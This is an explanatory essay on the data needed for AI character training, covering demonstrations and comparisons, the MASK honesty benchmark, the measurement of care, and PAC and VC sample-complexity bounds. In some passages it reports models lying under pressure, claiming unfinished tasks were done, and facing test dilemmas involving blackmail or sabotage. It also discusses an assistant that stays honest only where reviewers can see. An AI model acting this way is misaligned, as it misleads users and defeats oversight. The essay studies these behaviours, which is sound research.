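# How much data it takes to teach an AI system good character

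## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build AI assistants try to give them lasting dispositions, such as honesty or care for the user, mostly by using examples. They collect conversations for the system to copy and judgements about which of its answers are better, then adjust the system until its behaviour fits. This is called character training. Learning theory and experiments can both be used to study how many examples it needs and how well the result holds up in situations the examples did not contain.

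A developer who wants an assistant to be honest in every conversation could give it a list of rules, such as giving no statistic without a source, never claiming to have run a program that did not run, and admitting when it doesn't know the answer. Such rules are cheap because a modern language model can read them in its instructions at the start of each conversation, with no further training. Anyone can also check whether the assistant broke one. But in the 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert says that prompting of this kind "gets shockingly far, but not stable". The rules also leave cases out. If a user pastes in a weak business plan and asks whether it is ready for investors, the assistant can obey every rule and still mislead the user by discussing only the plan's good parts. The developer could instead train honesty itself, with examples from enough kinds of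 conversation that the assistant is also honest in kinds nobody listed. Those examples cost money, and the developer has to decide how many to pay for, which could be five hundred or half a million.

An *explicit rule* is an instruction in words for what to do under stated conditions. A *trait* is a lasting disposition, such as honesty or care, that shows in behavior across many situations. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction within training text, contrasting "I am risk-averse", which is evidence about who the assistant is, with "Whenever X, I do Y", which ties one act to one situation.

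*Character* is the whole set of a system's traits and how it weighs them against each other. For example, an assistant that is both honest and kind still has to decide how bluntly to discuss a user's business plan. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) define character similarly in *The importance of AI character*, as "a set of stable behavioural dispositions", and point out that an AI that rigidly follows fixed rules has a character too. A developer who chooses those rules is therefore also choosing a character. Companies differ on whether to favour rules or judgement. The AI company Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that describes its Claude models.

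*Sample complexity* is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated error with a stated confidence. In the usual form, given by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) in *Alignment via Generalization*, the learner gets m examples drawn at random from one source, and the question is how large m must be for it to reach an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. Suppose the assistant is capable of perfect honesty. Then ε = 0.01 could mean that it misleads the user in at most one conversation in a hundred, and δ = 0.05 would allow a one-in-twenty chance that it misses that target because of an unlucky draw of examples. Smaller error or higher confidence takes more examples, and so does a wider choice of possible rules or dispositions. The definition also requires that the conversations used to measure error come from the same source as the training examples, which matters a great deal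 for honesty.

### How a language model learns

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. At each point in web pages, books and code, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. This stage doesn't specifically reward honesty. The text includes the words of careful experts and swindlers, as well as novels about murderous computers, and the model learns to continue all of it.

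*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In the simplest version, the data are *demonstrations* for the model to copy, each consisting of a user's message and the reply a good assistant would give. The training step is the same as before. Language models write many of these demonstrations. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), the model Qwen-3.6-27B started from a written description of one value, such as "non-condescending engagement", listed 100 areas of conversation where the value matters, wrote user questions for each area, and answered them in line with the description. The pipeline ran until it had 5,000 examples per value.

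A *comparison* is a judgement that one of two responses is better. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes one as a prompt, two responses from a model, and a crowdworker's label for the better response. Comparisons suit qualities that people can recognise more easily than define. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used them to train a second model, called a preference model, that gives any response a score. If two responses' scores differ by Δ, the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^−Δ), which is about 88% when Δ is 2.

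Developers then use the scores for *reinforcement learning*, in which the model acts (for an assistant, mostly by writing replies), receives a score, and is adjusted to score higher. The model isn't shown the right answer at this stage, so it moves towards whatever the scorer rates well. Developers now combine several kinds of scorer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes teaching a model safety, accuracy, instruction-following and helpfulness with a broad set of demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning. Programs checked what they could verify, a judge applied written rubrics to individual tasks, and reward models calibrated to human judgements covered the rest.

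*Document training* is fine-tuning on texts that explain how the system behaves and why, and that resemble pretraining material, instead of on sample conversations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic fine-tuned Claude models on documents about the company's constitution and on fictional stories of AIs that behave well. They hypothesized that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it about AIs, a good part of which is science fiction. Training on documents is a way to change what the model falls back on.

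Most real projects combine these methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation of the whole procedure in *Open Character Training*. They began with about ten first-person sentences describing a persona, a consistent pattern of behaviour that a model can take on and a short description captures. One line for the humorous persona begins "I am not afraid to gently tease". For each comparison, a larger model playing the persona wrote the preferred response, and the model in training wrote the rejected one without instructions to play the persona. The team trained the model directly on these pairs. The model then generated 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the team trained it on those 12,000 transcripts as well.

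### Three questions inside "how much data?"

The developer with the honesty budget is really asking three things, and an answer to one of them can be useless for the others.

Sample complexity, in the strict sense, is the number of examples a model needs to learn a trait in familiar situations. Recent projects used 5,000 demonstrations to teach a single value, and 12,000 transcripts plus comparisons to teach a persona. The teams chose these sizes, and smaller sets might have worked as well. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* comes closer to a minimum, because it reports that Google's Gemma model improved only after more than about 2 million tokens of character training. These amounts are hard to compare because the projects counted different things and each set its own definition of success.

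*Identifiability* is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the true motive behind an assistant's conduct. Suppose one assistant avoids misleading people, while another avoids misleading them only in ways a reviewer would notice. If a competent reviewer checks every training conversation, the two can write the same replies and earn the same scores, so a million more conversations of that kind would not help tell them apart. More data helps with sample complexity, but here the developer needs another kind of evidence, such as conversations in which the assistant could deceive the usual reviewer and someone else knows the truth.

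*Does the trait hold in unfamiliar situations?* Researchers call a situation *out-of-distribution* when the training data contained nothing like it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a program that learns to detect cows from photographs of cows in grassy fields. The program may rely on the grass and so miss a cow standing on sand, and more photographs of fields would not fix that.

An assistant can learn to behave well only in situations that resemble its training data. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas reduced the rate of bad conduct to about 1%. Training on 3 million tokens of ordinary conversations, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, produced the same improvement.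 The dilemma training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, while the model trained on the advice conversations did best on them.

The problem of motive and the problem of unfamiliar situations overlap in practice. The two assistants above behave differently only when the reviewer cannot see what they do. If the training data include no such situations, the difference will first appear after release.

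### Where the question came from

Treating an assistant's good conduct as a short list of trainable qualities goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. In that paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words for being simple and memorable, and conceded that all three are partly subjective and will sometimes conflict. Lambert calls the trio arguably the first public specification of an AI's character.

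Askell and colleagues' account of honesty asks for more than true statements. The assistant should be calibrated, so that it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and it should be honest about its own abilities and knowledge. They warned that imitating what a humble and honest expert would say is not enough to make it honest about itself. An expert's "I'm not sure" is honest because the expert isn't sure, but a model that copies the phrase may well know the answer. It may also copy an expert's confident replies without having the expert's knowledge. The right demonstration therefore depends on what the model knows, and even a large set of good human examples doesn't account for that. Honesty is more objective than the other two aims, however, and they thought more of its training might be possible without human input, for example by training a model's stated confidence against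 facts.

The same work contains an early hint that a handful of examples can have a large effect. To make a pretrained model behave like an assistant, the researchers placed 14 fictional conversations, totalling 4,600 words, before each new conversation. None of the 14 showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, apparently because the conversations had evoked a whole personality that included refusing.

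In April 2022, Bai and colleagues reported on comparisons collected at scale, about 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness over three rounds. They collected no separate set for honesty because, as they wrote in a footnote, they suspected that other methods could teach it better and with less effort than human feedback alone.

Their results partly support the suspicion. The researchers told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and that they should pick the more helpful and honest response, and the training improved the larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. But the researchers did not expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. The preference model had a similar weakness. In one test, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The preference model strongly favoured a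 fluent response that gives the number of electors as 270, when there are 538, over one in which the assistant admits it doesn't know. More comparisons from the same workers would presumably have trained the model to match the same preferences more closely.

In August 2022 the researcher Jacob Hilton directly addressed the question of quantity in *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* Hilton treated a large part of alignment as a problem of data quality, because if errors in the training data make bad conduct score better than good conduct, the training will produce bad conduct. How a developer can deal with errors depends on how much data there is. With a large data set the developer has to delegate, which means choosing and training labellers, checking their work, and guarding against anyone who inserts errors on purpose. With a small one the developer can scrutinise every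 example, and perhaps even consult the public about them. Since a real project may collect both a lot of rougher data and a little very good data, Hilton asked more generally how likely a system is to come out aligned given the project's *quality-quantity curve*, the amount of data it gathers at each level of quality.

Hilton did not settle on an answer. Larger models learn from fewer examples, especially after pretraining, and a model that already understands what people want may need very little data to learn to pursue it. But reinforcement learning uses data inefficiently. A program that starts from nothing needs tens or hundreds of millions of samples to play simple video games very well. Methods that use less human data also have risks. They may be unstable, and a model that learns all about how its evaluators work is better able to exploit them.

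In the comments, one reader wanted to aim for under a few hundred hours of human feedback. Hilton answered that recent projects had used thousands, and that developers would probably accept spending more than 1% of total training costs on alignment. The more serious objection was that data do not determine how a system generalises, because many different dispositions fit any training set equally well and some of them are bad. Hilton agreed that good data do not guarantee good conduct elsewhere, but said the post dealt only with whether the data favour the right behaviour to begin with. The curve is therefore useful for the question about familiar situations, but much less so for the other two.

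Since 2022, models have come to write so much of the data that examples are now less scarce than the care that goes into each one. Maiya and colleagues wrote about ten sentences per persona by hand, few enough to debate word by word, and an automated process turned them into thousands of transcripts that no person needs to read. Kutasov and colleagues measured the effect of careful editing on their advice conversations. In the last step of their procedure, Claude reread each conversation next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Without this step, the rate of bad conduct on the dilemma tests rose to 19%, which they count as a nineteenfold difference. But because a language model did the editing, any blind spot it had could end up in every example it rewrote.

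## Stating the trait and the error that is acceptable

"Be honest" is too loose an instruction to count errors against. Before asking how many examples it takes to teach honesty, a developer has to make five choices that determine whether a given reply fails and how much failure is acceptable.

A situation x is all the input the assistant has when it replies, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any files. For each x, the developer needs a set A(x) of acceptable replies, because honesty rarely dictates a single answer. For the user with the weak business plan, A(x) includes both blunt and gentle lists of the plan's flaws, but not a reply that covers only its strengths. The developer also needs a distribution D, which gives how often each situation comes up. The assistant's error is Pr[y ∉ A(x)], the probability that its reply y falls outside the acceptable set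 when x is drawn from D. Following Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, the developer completes the target by setting the tolerated error ε and the allowed chance δ that the assistant's error exceeds ε.

The developer also has to weight each failure by how much it matters. Suppose the assistant gives an insincere compliment in 1 conversation in 100, claims to have run a program it didn't run in 1 in 1,000, and misstates what it believes about a drug dose in 1 in 100,000. The developer gives these failures weights of 1, 20 and 1,000. Multiplying rate by weight gives 0.01 for the compliments, 0.02 for the programs and 0.01 for the doses. The next batch of examples should probably target the false claims about programs, although they are neither the most common failure nor the most serious. Different weights could change that priority, and the developer can't get the weights from learning theory.

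Of the five, δ is the one developers hardly ever observe. It describes what would happen over many training runs, each with a fresh draw of examples, and few people can afford to train a large model twenty times to find out. The confidence intervals that companies publish mostly cover luck in the choice of *test* questions.

### Average error and worst-case error

The error defined above is an *average error*, because it pools failures over all of D. *Worst-case error* is the highest probability of failure in any single situation from a stated set.

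Average error and worst-case error can be very different. Suppose that in 1% of conversations, the user asks whether the assistant caused a problem. An assistant that always lies in response to this question, and is otherwise honest, has an average error of 1% and a worst-case error of 100%. An assistant that misleads people at random in 1% of conversations of every kind has the same average error, but its worst-case error is also 1%. Both assistants meet a target of ε = 0.01, because the usual guarantee with ε and δ covers only the average.

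A worst-case target has to specify which situations it covers, because some possible input will probably make any current language model fail. A compromise is to divide the situations into groups, such as medical questions or reports on the assistant's own work, and require an error below ε within each. This catches a concentrated failure only if someone thought to define the right group, and confirming a very low error rate takes many more tests than estimating an average.

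Some traits need a stricter standard than others. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2019) quotes the philosopher Mark Alfano's distinction between high-fidelity virtues, which allow nearly certain predictions of what a person who has them will do, and low-fidelity virtues, which allow only weak ones. An assistant's honesty about its own work should be high-fidelity, but its playfulness can be low-fidelity, because missing half its chances for a joke does no harm.

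### Honesty, and how MASK scores it

A system is honest when it says what it believes, and accurate when its beliefs match the facts. A model can therefore be honest but mistaken, or know the truth and lie about it. Tests that only compare answers with the facts reward models for knowing more, even if they are no more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts TruthfulQA among these tests, so the gains that Bai and colleagues reported on it are weak evidence about honesty.

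MASK separates honesty from accuracy by questioning the model under two conditions. One sample question, from Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, is whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester asks this neutrally three times, then asks two related questions. If all the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. In a separate conversation, the model gets a reason to say the opposite, such as a job writing publicity for a mammoth exhibit. A second language model reads the response and records which answer, if any, it commits to as the model's statement. A program compares the statement with the belief and records a lie if they differ. It also compares the belief with the known facts to produce a separate accuracy score.

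Ren and colleagues ran 30 models on 1,500 examples. Among the ten models whose lie rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, on 63.0%. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A one-sentence instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty scores of two older Llama-2 models by 12.2% and 8.8%. A method that adjusted the models' internal representations raised them by 6.6% and 13.1%. The two methods worked about equally well, but the models still lied often with either one.

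Contributors wrote the prompts adversarially against seven models of the time, so D here is a set of deliberately hard situations. These rates therefore don't estimate how often the models lie in ordinary use.

MASK also accepts evasive replies and any reply from a model that has no stable belief to contradict. According to Scale AI, these cases make up roughly 25–35% of responses, and its leaderboard ranks models by 1 − P(lie), which counts them all in the model's favour. *smarter models lie less*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such a score can rise because models become more evasive or more inconsistent. The objection seems right, although "I'd rather not say" is an honest reply. Publishing the share of plainly honest answers next to the share of lies would mostly address the objection.

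Ren and colleagues also deliberately excluded omissions and scored only explicit falsehoods, so the assistant that praises a weak plan's strengths and stops there would pass. So would a model that lied in the same way under neutral questioning and under pressure, because its lies would be counted as inaccuracy. The researchers did check GPT-4o's own account by removing the pressure and asking whether its previous answer had been true. Its admissions matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. That is reassuring about ordinary lies told under pressure, but much less so about a consistent liar, since the check again relies on the model's word.

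The automated scoring also makes errors. On 150 examples the researchers labelled by hand, it agreed with them 86.4% of the time. That is accurate enough to tell a model that lies on 60% of examples from one that lies on 30%, but not accurate enough for ε = 0.01. If the scoring wrongly flagged even 5% of honest replies, a model that lies 1% of the time would appear to lie about 6% of the time, and people would have to recheck the flagged replies because most of them would be honest.

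Scores have since risen a lot. As of September 2025, on Scale AI's private set of 500 examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3%, or 82.1% when it could reason before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95.3%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests from April 2026, lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one person's project, reports results for seven newer models. Most still fit the old trend of honesty falling as computing power rises, but two were far more honest than the trend would predict.

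The rise has not been steady. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, that model was less honest on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The extra failures came when a system prompt steered the model towards a false claim, such as that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning the model recognised that the claim was false, but it wrote it anyway, partly because it judged the request "low-harm". In effect it weighted lies by how much harm they would do, while MASK counts every lie equally. It's also debatable whether all of these were lies. Ren and colleagues define a lie as requiring an intent to make someone believe it. They tried to build that intent into the scenarios but did not check for it in the scoring.

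The same model improved in other situations. Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated investigations with AI investigators, and found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest towards users than earlier models. It less often claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, calls the overall change in honesty a net regression. It may well be a net gain for someone who delegates coding to the model.

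### Care, and the people who stand in for the user

Honesty is convenient to score because the statement and the belief being compared both come from the model. Whether a reply shows care depends on the user's interests, so the acceptable set is A(x, u), where u is what would be good for that user. Because the scorer doesn't see u, developers instead have a rater, such as a crowdworker, a clinician or another language model, read the transcript and judge whether the reply looks caring.

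Suppose many people send an assistant the same message, asking for a resignation letter tonight. Four in five have a new job and have thought about leaving for months. The rest have had a terrible day and have no savings. Raters who see only the message will reasonably approve of an assistant that writes the letter at once, so it gets a perfect score while letting down 20% of the people it serves. More ratings of such transcripts would not reveal this. An assistant that first asked whether the person had another job lined up could do right by everyone, but raters might mark it down for being slow.

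Raters also judge too early. They read a reply within minutes, but its effect on someone's work or friendships may take months to appear. Users know more about their own lives than any outside rater, but they also judge early, and they are sometimes pleased by replies that don't help them.

Expert raters avoid some of these problems but introduce their own disputes. In its mental-health tests, Anthropic marked Mythos 5.1 down for implicitly validating self-harm as a way of coping when it acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief. The same responses discouraged self-harm and directed the person to human support. A commentator on the system card doubts that removing such acknowledgments would be an improvement, and suspects that professional guidance partly reflects a wish to avoid blame and may differ from what works best for people already in trouble. Expert approval is a different target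 from the person's later wellbeing, so data on it can't settle which responses help people most.

In Anthropic's audit, the measure closest to a direct score for care is "good for the user", which covers actions that broadly support users' flourishing. Separate measures cover warmth and support for the user's autonomy. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 often did better than Mythos 5 on measures of this kind, including "good for the user", but did worse on warmth and was more inclined to dismiss or moralise. A developer who used warmth to measure care would have concluded that care declined. These audits also put no real person's interests at stake, because an AI investigator sets up the conversation and plays the user.

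A usable target for care has to specify what will be measured in its place. For example, the target might be that in at most 2% of conversations, two clinicians who have read the person's case notes, which the assistant has not seen, judge the reply to be against that person's interests. This is narrower than care, but the clinicians at least know something about u, and a follow-up with the same people three months later could show how good the clinicians' judgement was.

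### Could a finite set of rules capture a trait?

The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody can write A(x) out as rules, though having such rules would make all this easier. He starts from a kind person, who reliably notices what kindness calls for, and denies that what this person knows is a set of general principles from which the right act follows once the facts are known. However carefully someone writes the code, in some cases applying it mechanically will strike the kind person as wrong. Since the person's understanding of kindness hasn't changed in these cases, McDowell concludes that it was never the code.

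McDowell thinks a kind person's judgements can have the consistency that knowledge requires without following a rule. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004, and insists on having continued in the same way. The pupil could also misapply any rule the teacher offers. McDowell argues that if even arithmetic ultimately rests on people finding the same continuations natural, it is a prejudice to demand an explicit rule before counting moral judgement as consistent.

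Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith responded to views of this kind in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start from a premise most of their opponents accept, that two acts alike in every descriptive respect must be alike morally. It follows that some list, perhaps an infinite one, covers all the descriptive ways in which an act can be right. People learn moral concepts from finitely many examples and apply them to new cases with a fair amount of agreement. They couldn't do this if the items on the list had nothing in common except being right, because examples from a patternless list give no basis for judging the next case. So there must be a pattern, whether or not anyone can state it.

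A defender of McDowell can say that only someone who already shares the relevant concerns can see the pattern, so an outsider with a complete physical description of every kind act would not see what they have in common. This may be true of what a person can see, but it is harder to maintain about what a learner can pick up, since whatever the learner responds to in a new case has to be present there.

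For training, much of the disagreement goes away once we recognize that a rule can exist, and be learned, even if nobody can state it briefly. A trained network is finite. If one became reliably kind, its billions of internal numbers would completely specify how it behaves, but no person could use them as a code of conduct. McDowell would be right that no handbook captures kindness, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith would be right that there was something to learn.

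Some researchers in machine ethics treated virtue's lack of a code of rules as a reason to avoid it altogether. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, rejects a simple form of this argument, which holds that virtue is not computable because machines follow rules and virtuous people don't. Stenseke looks to neural networks, which can pick up context-sensitive information without general rules. The computer running a network follows rules of arithmetic, but those rules don't determine what the network learns about kindness.

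A pattern can exist and still take many examples to learn, because some finite patterns are so irregular that a learner would have to see nearly every case. People learn moral concepts, but that shows only that creatures who start with human inclinations can learn them. A system with other inclinations could agree with every example and then judge new cases differently, as the pupil does at 1000.

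### Learning virtue from people one admires

Govindarajulu and colleagues tried to put this kind of learning into formal logic. They build on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who holds that people learn "honest" roughly as they learn "water", by pointing to instances instead of starting from a definition. People pick out the instances through admiration. In the formal version, agent a admires an action by another agent b if a is pleased by the action and believes it was good. An action is good if the states of the world it starts are worth more in total, up to some time limit, than the states it ends. If a admires b's actions at least n times, b becomes an exemplar for a.

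A trait pairs a kind of situation with a kind of action. An agent has the trait if it has performed the action in at least m situations, all of that kind. The learner studies an exemplar, comes to believe that the exemplar has the trait, and then acts the same way. To generalise, the system replaces whatever differs between cases with a variable, so "honest when talking with Jack" and "honest when talking with Jill" become "honest when talking with anyone".

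In the demonstration, an agent watches a seller it already regards as an exemplar correctly describe a new item as new and an old item as old. When asked about a third item, which it believes to be old, the agent says it is old. As in MASK, honesty here depends on whether statements match beliefs. But under the learned trait, the agent states what it believes when it also believes that doing so does more good than harm. The trait doesn't specify what to do when telling the truth has a downside, and those are the cases MASK tests.

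The paper lists some of what its model lacks, including an account of where the utilities come from, a treatment of uncertainty, and realistic cases. In the terms used here, the model has an acceptable action but no D, ε or δ, so it can't be used to state how often the learner will go wrong after seeing m cases. It also defines an agent as virtuous to degree n if at least n agents treat it as an exemplar, so a charming fraud could qualify.

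The demonstration's biggest omission is how a real learner would work out what the seller's two remarks had in common. Two observations are enough only because the demonstration starts with "honesty" as a ready-made type of action and a small vocabulary for describing situations. If the vocabulary also included "customer", then "honest with customers" would generalise the same observations just as well as "honest with anyone", and the definitions give no reason to prefer either.

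## Estimating how many examples a rule and a disposition need

Further observations of the seller would rule out some of the candidate traits, such as honesty with customers only. Learning theory relates the number of observations a learner needs to the number of candidates it starts with. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) founded the branch now called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. "Approximately" refers to the tolerated error ε, and "probably" to the confidence 1 − δ.

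Valiant counted a machine as having learned a task if it acquired the program without being explicitly programmed, and regarded many ordinary kinds of teaching as a mix of learning and programming. He gives the example of an urn that holds marbles of several types in unknown proportions. If there are 100 types, about 21,000 random draws are enough to be 99% sure that the types not yet seen make up less than 1% of the marbles. Dozens of types may be missing from the sample, but together they are so rare that the next marble will hardly ever be one of them. A sample of conversations can miss rare kinds in the same way, which is why PAC guarantees cover only average error.

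### Counting the candidates

Suppose the assistant has to decide whether to volunteer an unwelcome fact, such as a flaw in a user's business plan. The developer describes each situation by 20 yes/no features, including whether the user asked for a judgement, whether money is at stake and whether the user seems distressed. This gives 2^20 possible situations, about a million. Each training example pairs one situation with the correct verdict, "volunteer it" or "don't".

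A hypothesis h gives a verdict for every situation. The *hypothesis class* H is the set of hypotheses the learner chooses from, and |H| is the number of hypotheses in it. The simplest bound assumes that some hypothesis in H gives the correct verdict in every situation, that the learner returns a hypothesis that fits all m of its examples, and that those examples are independent random draws from the distribution of situations the assistant will meet in use.

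The textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, derives the bound in a few steps. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is above ε. A bad hypothesis gives the right verdict on one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and on all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. This is no more than |H|e^(−εm), because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε). Requiring the result to be at most δ and solving for m gives

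m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ln is the natural logarithm. With that many examples, the learner's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a tolerated error of 1%, doubling the number of candidates adds ln 2/0.01, or about 69 examples. Reaching 95% confidence adds about 300, however many candidates there are. Halving the tolerated error doubles the total.

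We can compare three classes for the 20 features. A *conjunction* is a rule that applies when all the conditions on a list hold, such as "volunteer the flaw if the user asked for a judgement, money is at stake and the user doesn't already know". Each feature must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter, so there are 3^20 conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. The bound is (20 ln 3 + ln 20)/0.01, or about 2,500 examples.

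A disposition is more like a *weighing*. Each feature counts for or against speaking up by some amount, and the assistant speaks up if the total passes a threshold. This is a crude model of care or honesty, but it lets a strong consideration outweigh several weak ones. The weights can take infinitely many values, but many settings give the same verdicts in all of the million situations, so there are at most 2^400 distinct weighings. This gives a bound of about 28,000 examples.

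The third class contains all 2^(2^20) possible patterns of verdicts, and the bound is about 73 million examples, some 70 times the number of situations. Knowing one verdict in an arbitrary pattern doesn't help predict another, so the learner can only memorise. If all situations were equally common, memorising would reach 1% error after about 4.8 million examples, so the bound is sufficient but not the minimum. Human reviewers could not provide either number of examples, so a sufficiently irregular "disposition" would be unlearnable in practice even with only 20 features.

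### Noisy labels

The people who label examples make mistakes and disagree with each other, so often no hypothesis fits all the verdicts. The learner can then only look for the hypothesis with the fewest mismatches. The danger is that a poor hypothesis looks good by luck. For a single hypothesis, the chance that its error rate on m examples falls more than ε below its true rate is at most e^(−2mε²). Allowing for all |H| hypotheses as before gives

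m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

In this formula, ε is the gap between the learner's error on its training examples and its error in use. The error in use may be larger than ε, because even the best hypothesis in H may disagree with a tenth of the labels. At ε = 0.01, noise multiplies the number of examples needed by 50.

| What the learner considers | Candidates | Clean labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
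| Conjunctions of conditions | 3^20 | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| Weighings of 20 considerations | at most 2^400 | 28,000 | 1.4 million |
| Arbitrary patterns | 2^(2^20) | 73 million | 3.6 billion |

A rule can take more examples to learn when the labels are noisy than a disposition to weigh considerations takes when they are clean. A developer with noisy labels may therefore do better to have examples labeled more carefully than to collect more of them.

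Labels can also be consistent and still match no hypothesis in H, for instance if one experienced reviewer applies a standard more complicated than any of the learner's hypotheses. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The number of examples needed depends on the *diameter* K of H, the largest number of situations on which two of its hypotheses disagree. If K is finite, the number of examples grows with 1/ε, as it does for clean labels, but with an extra factor that grows as the cube root of K. If K is infinite, the number of examples again grows with 1/ε².

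The saving in examples comes from memorising verdicts, which helps only if situations recur. Two users hardly ever have the same conversation with an assistant, so K is effectively unlimited. A consistent reviewer helps much more if H contains the reviewer's actual standard, because the clean-label formula then applies. That is a reason to let the learner consider complicated dispositions, provided there is some other way to limit the number of examples a large class needs.

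### VC dimension and the fewest examples any learner needs

Counting candidates doesn't work for an infinite class, such as rules that weigh features and whose weights can take any numerical value. Such a class can instead be measured by its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number d of situations for which the class can produce all 2^d patterns of verdicts. For example, rules that accept the numbers within one interval can produce every pattern of verdicts on two numbers. With three numbers, no interval includes the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so d = 2.

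*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues) proves that a learner can meet every ε and δ under every distribution if and only if d is finite. For clean labels, the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) examples is enough. Weighings of n features have d = n + 1, which is 21 here, so the formula gives about 174,000 examples. That is six times the plain count's figure, which makes explicit VC bounds like this one a poor basis for planning how many examples to collect. For noisy labels, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d/ε².

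Their value is in comparing classes, because d also limits how *few* examples can be enough. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, gives the known lower bound: for errors up to 1/8 and confidence of at least 99%, no learner can succeed under every distribution with fewer examples than the larger of

(d − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ)

Hanneke then constructed a learner that comes within a constant factor of this limit. It trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. This result settled a decades-old question by showing that the minimum number of examples is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

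An arbitrary pattern over the 20 features has a d of 2^20, so every learner needs at least 3.3 million examples to reach 1% error. The lower bound for the weighing is only about 460 examples, so it could require far fewer than 28,000.

A conjunction of up to 20 conditions has a VC dimension of at least 20. Among the 20 situations in which exactly one feature is absent, it can reject any group and accept the rest by requiring the features that the rejected situations lack. Its VC dimension is also at most 21, the figure for a weighing of 20 considerations, because every conjunction is a weighing that gives each required feature equal weight and sets the threshold so high that all of them must be present. The rule and the weighing therefore have almost the same VC dimension, and by Hanneke's theorem the best learners need numbers of examples of the same order for both. Most of the gap between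 2,500 and 28,000 comes from how crude the counting is. So even before accounting for the learner's prior, there is no large general penalty for teaching a disposition of this simple form instead of a rule.

### What the learner already favours

So far, the bounds have treated all candidates alike. A *prior* instead gives each hypothesis h a probability P(h) before the learner sees any of the new examples. The earlier derivation in effect gave every hypothesis an equal share, δ/|H|, of the permitted chance of failure. The *Occam bound*, which Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, explains and proves, gives h the share δP(h). The shares still add up to at most δ. A bad h fits all m examples with probability at most e^(−εm), and requiring this to be at most δP(h) gives

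m ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The only change is that ln(1/P(h)) has replaced ln|H|. With noisy labels, the same replacement goes into the formula with 2ε².

Suppose the learner gives the right disposition a prior probability of 2^−10, or about one in a thousand, and always picks the most probable hypothesis that fits its examples. Then (10 ln 2 + ln 20)/0.01, or about 1,000 examples, are enough. This is less than half the number needed for a conjunction when the learner considers all 3.5 billion conjunctions equally likely. The formula uses the disposition's prior probability instead of the size of its class, so the result is the same even if the disposition is a complicated weighing from a class of 2^400.

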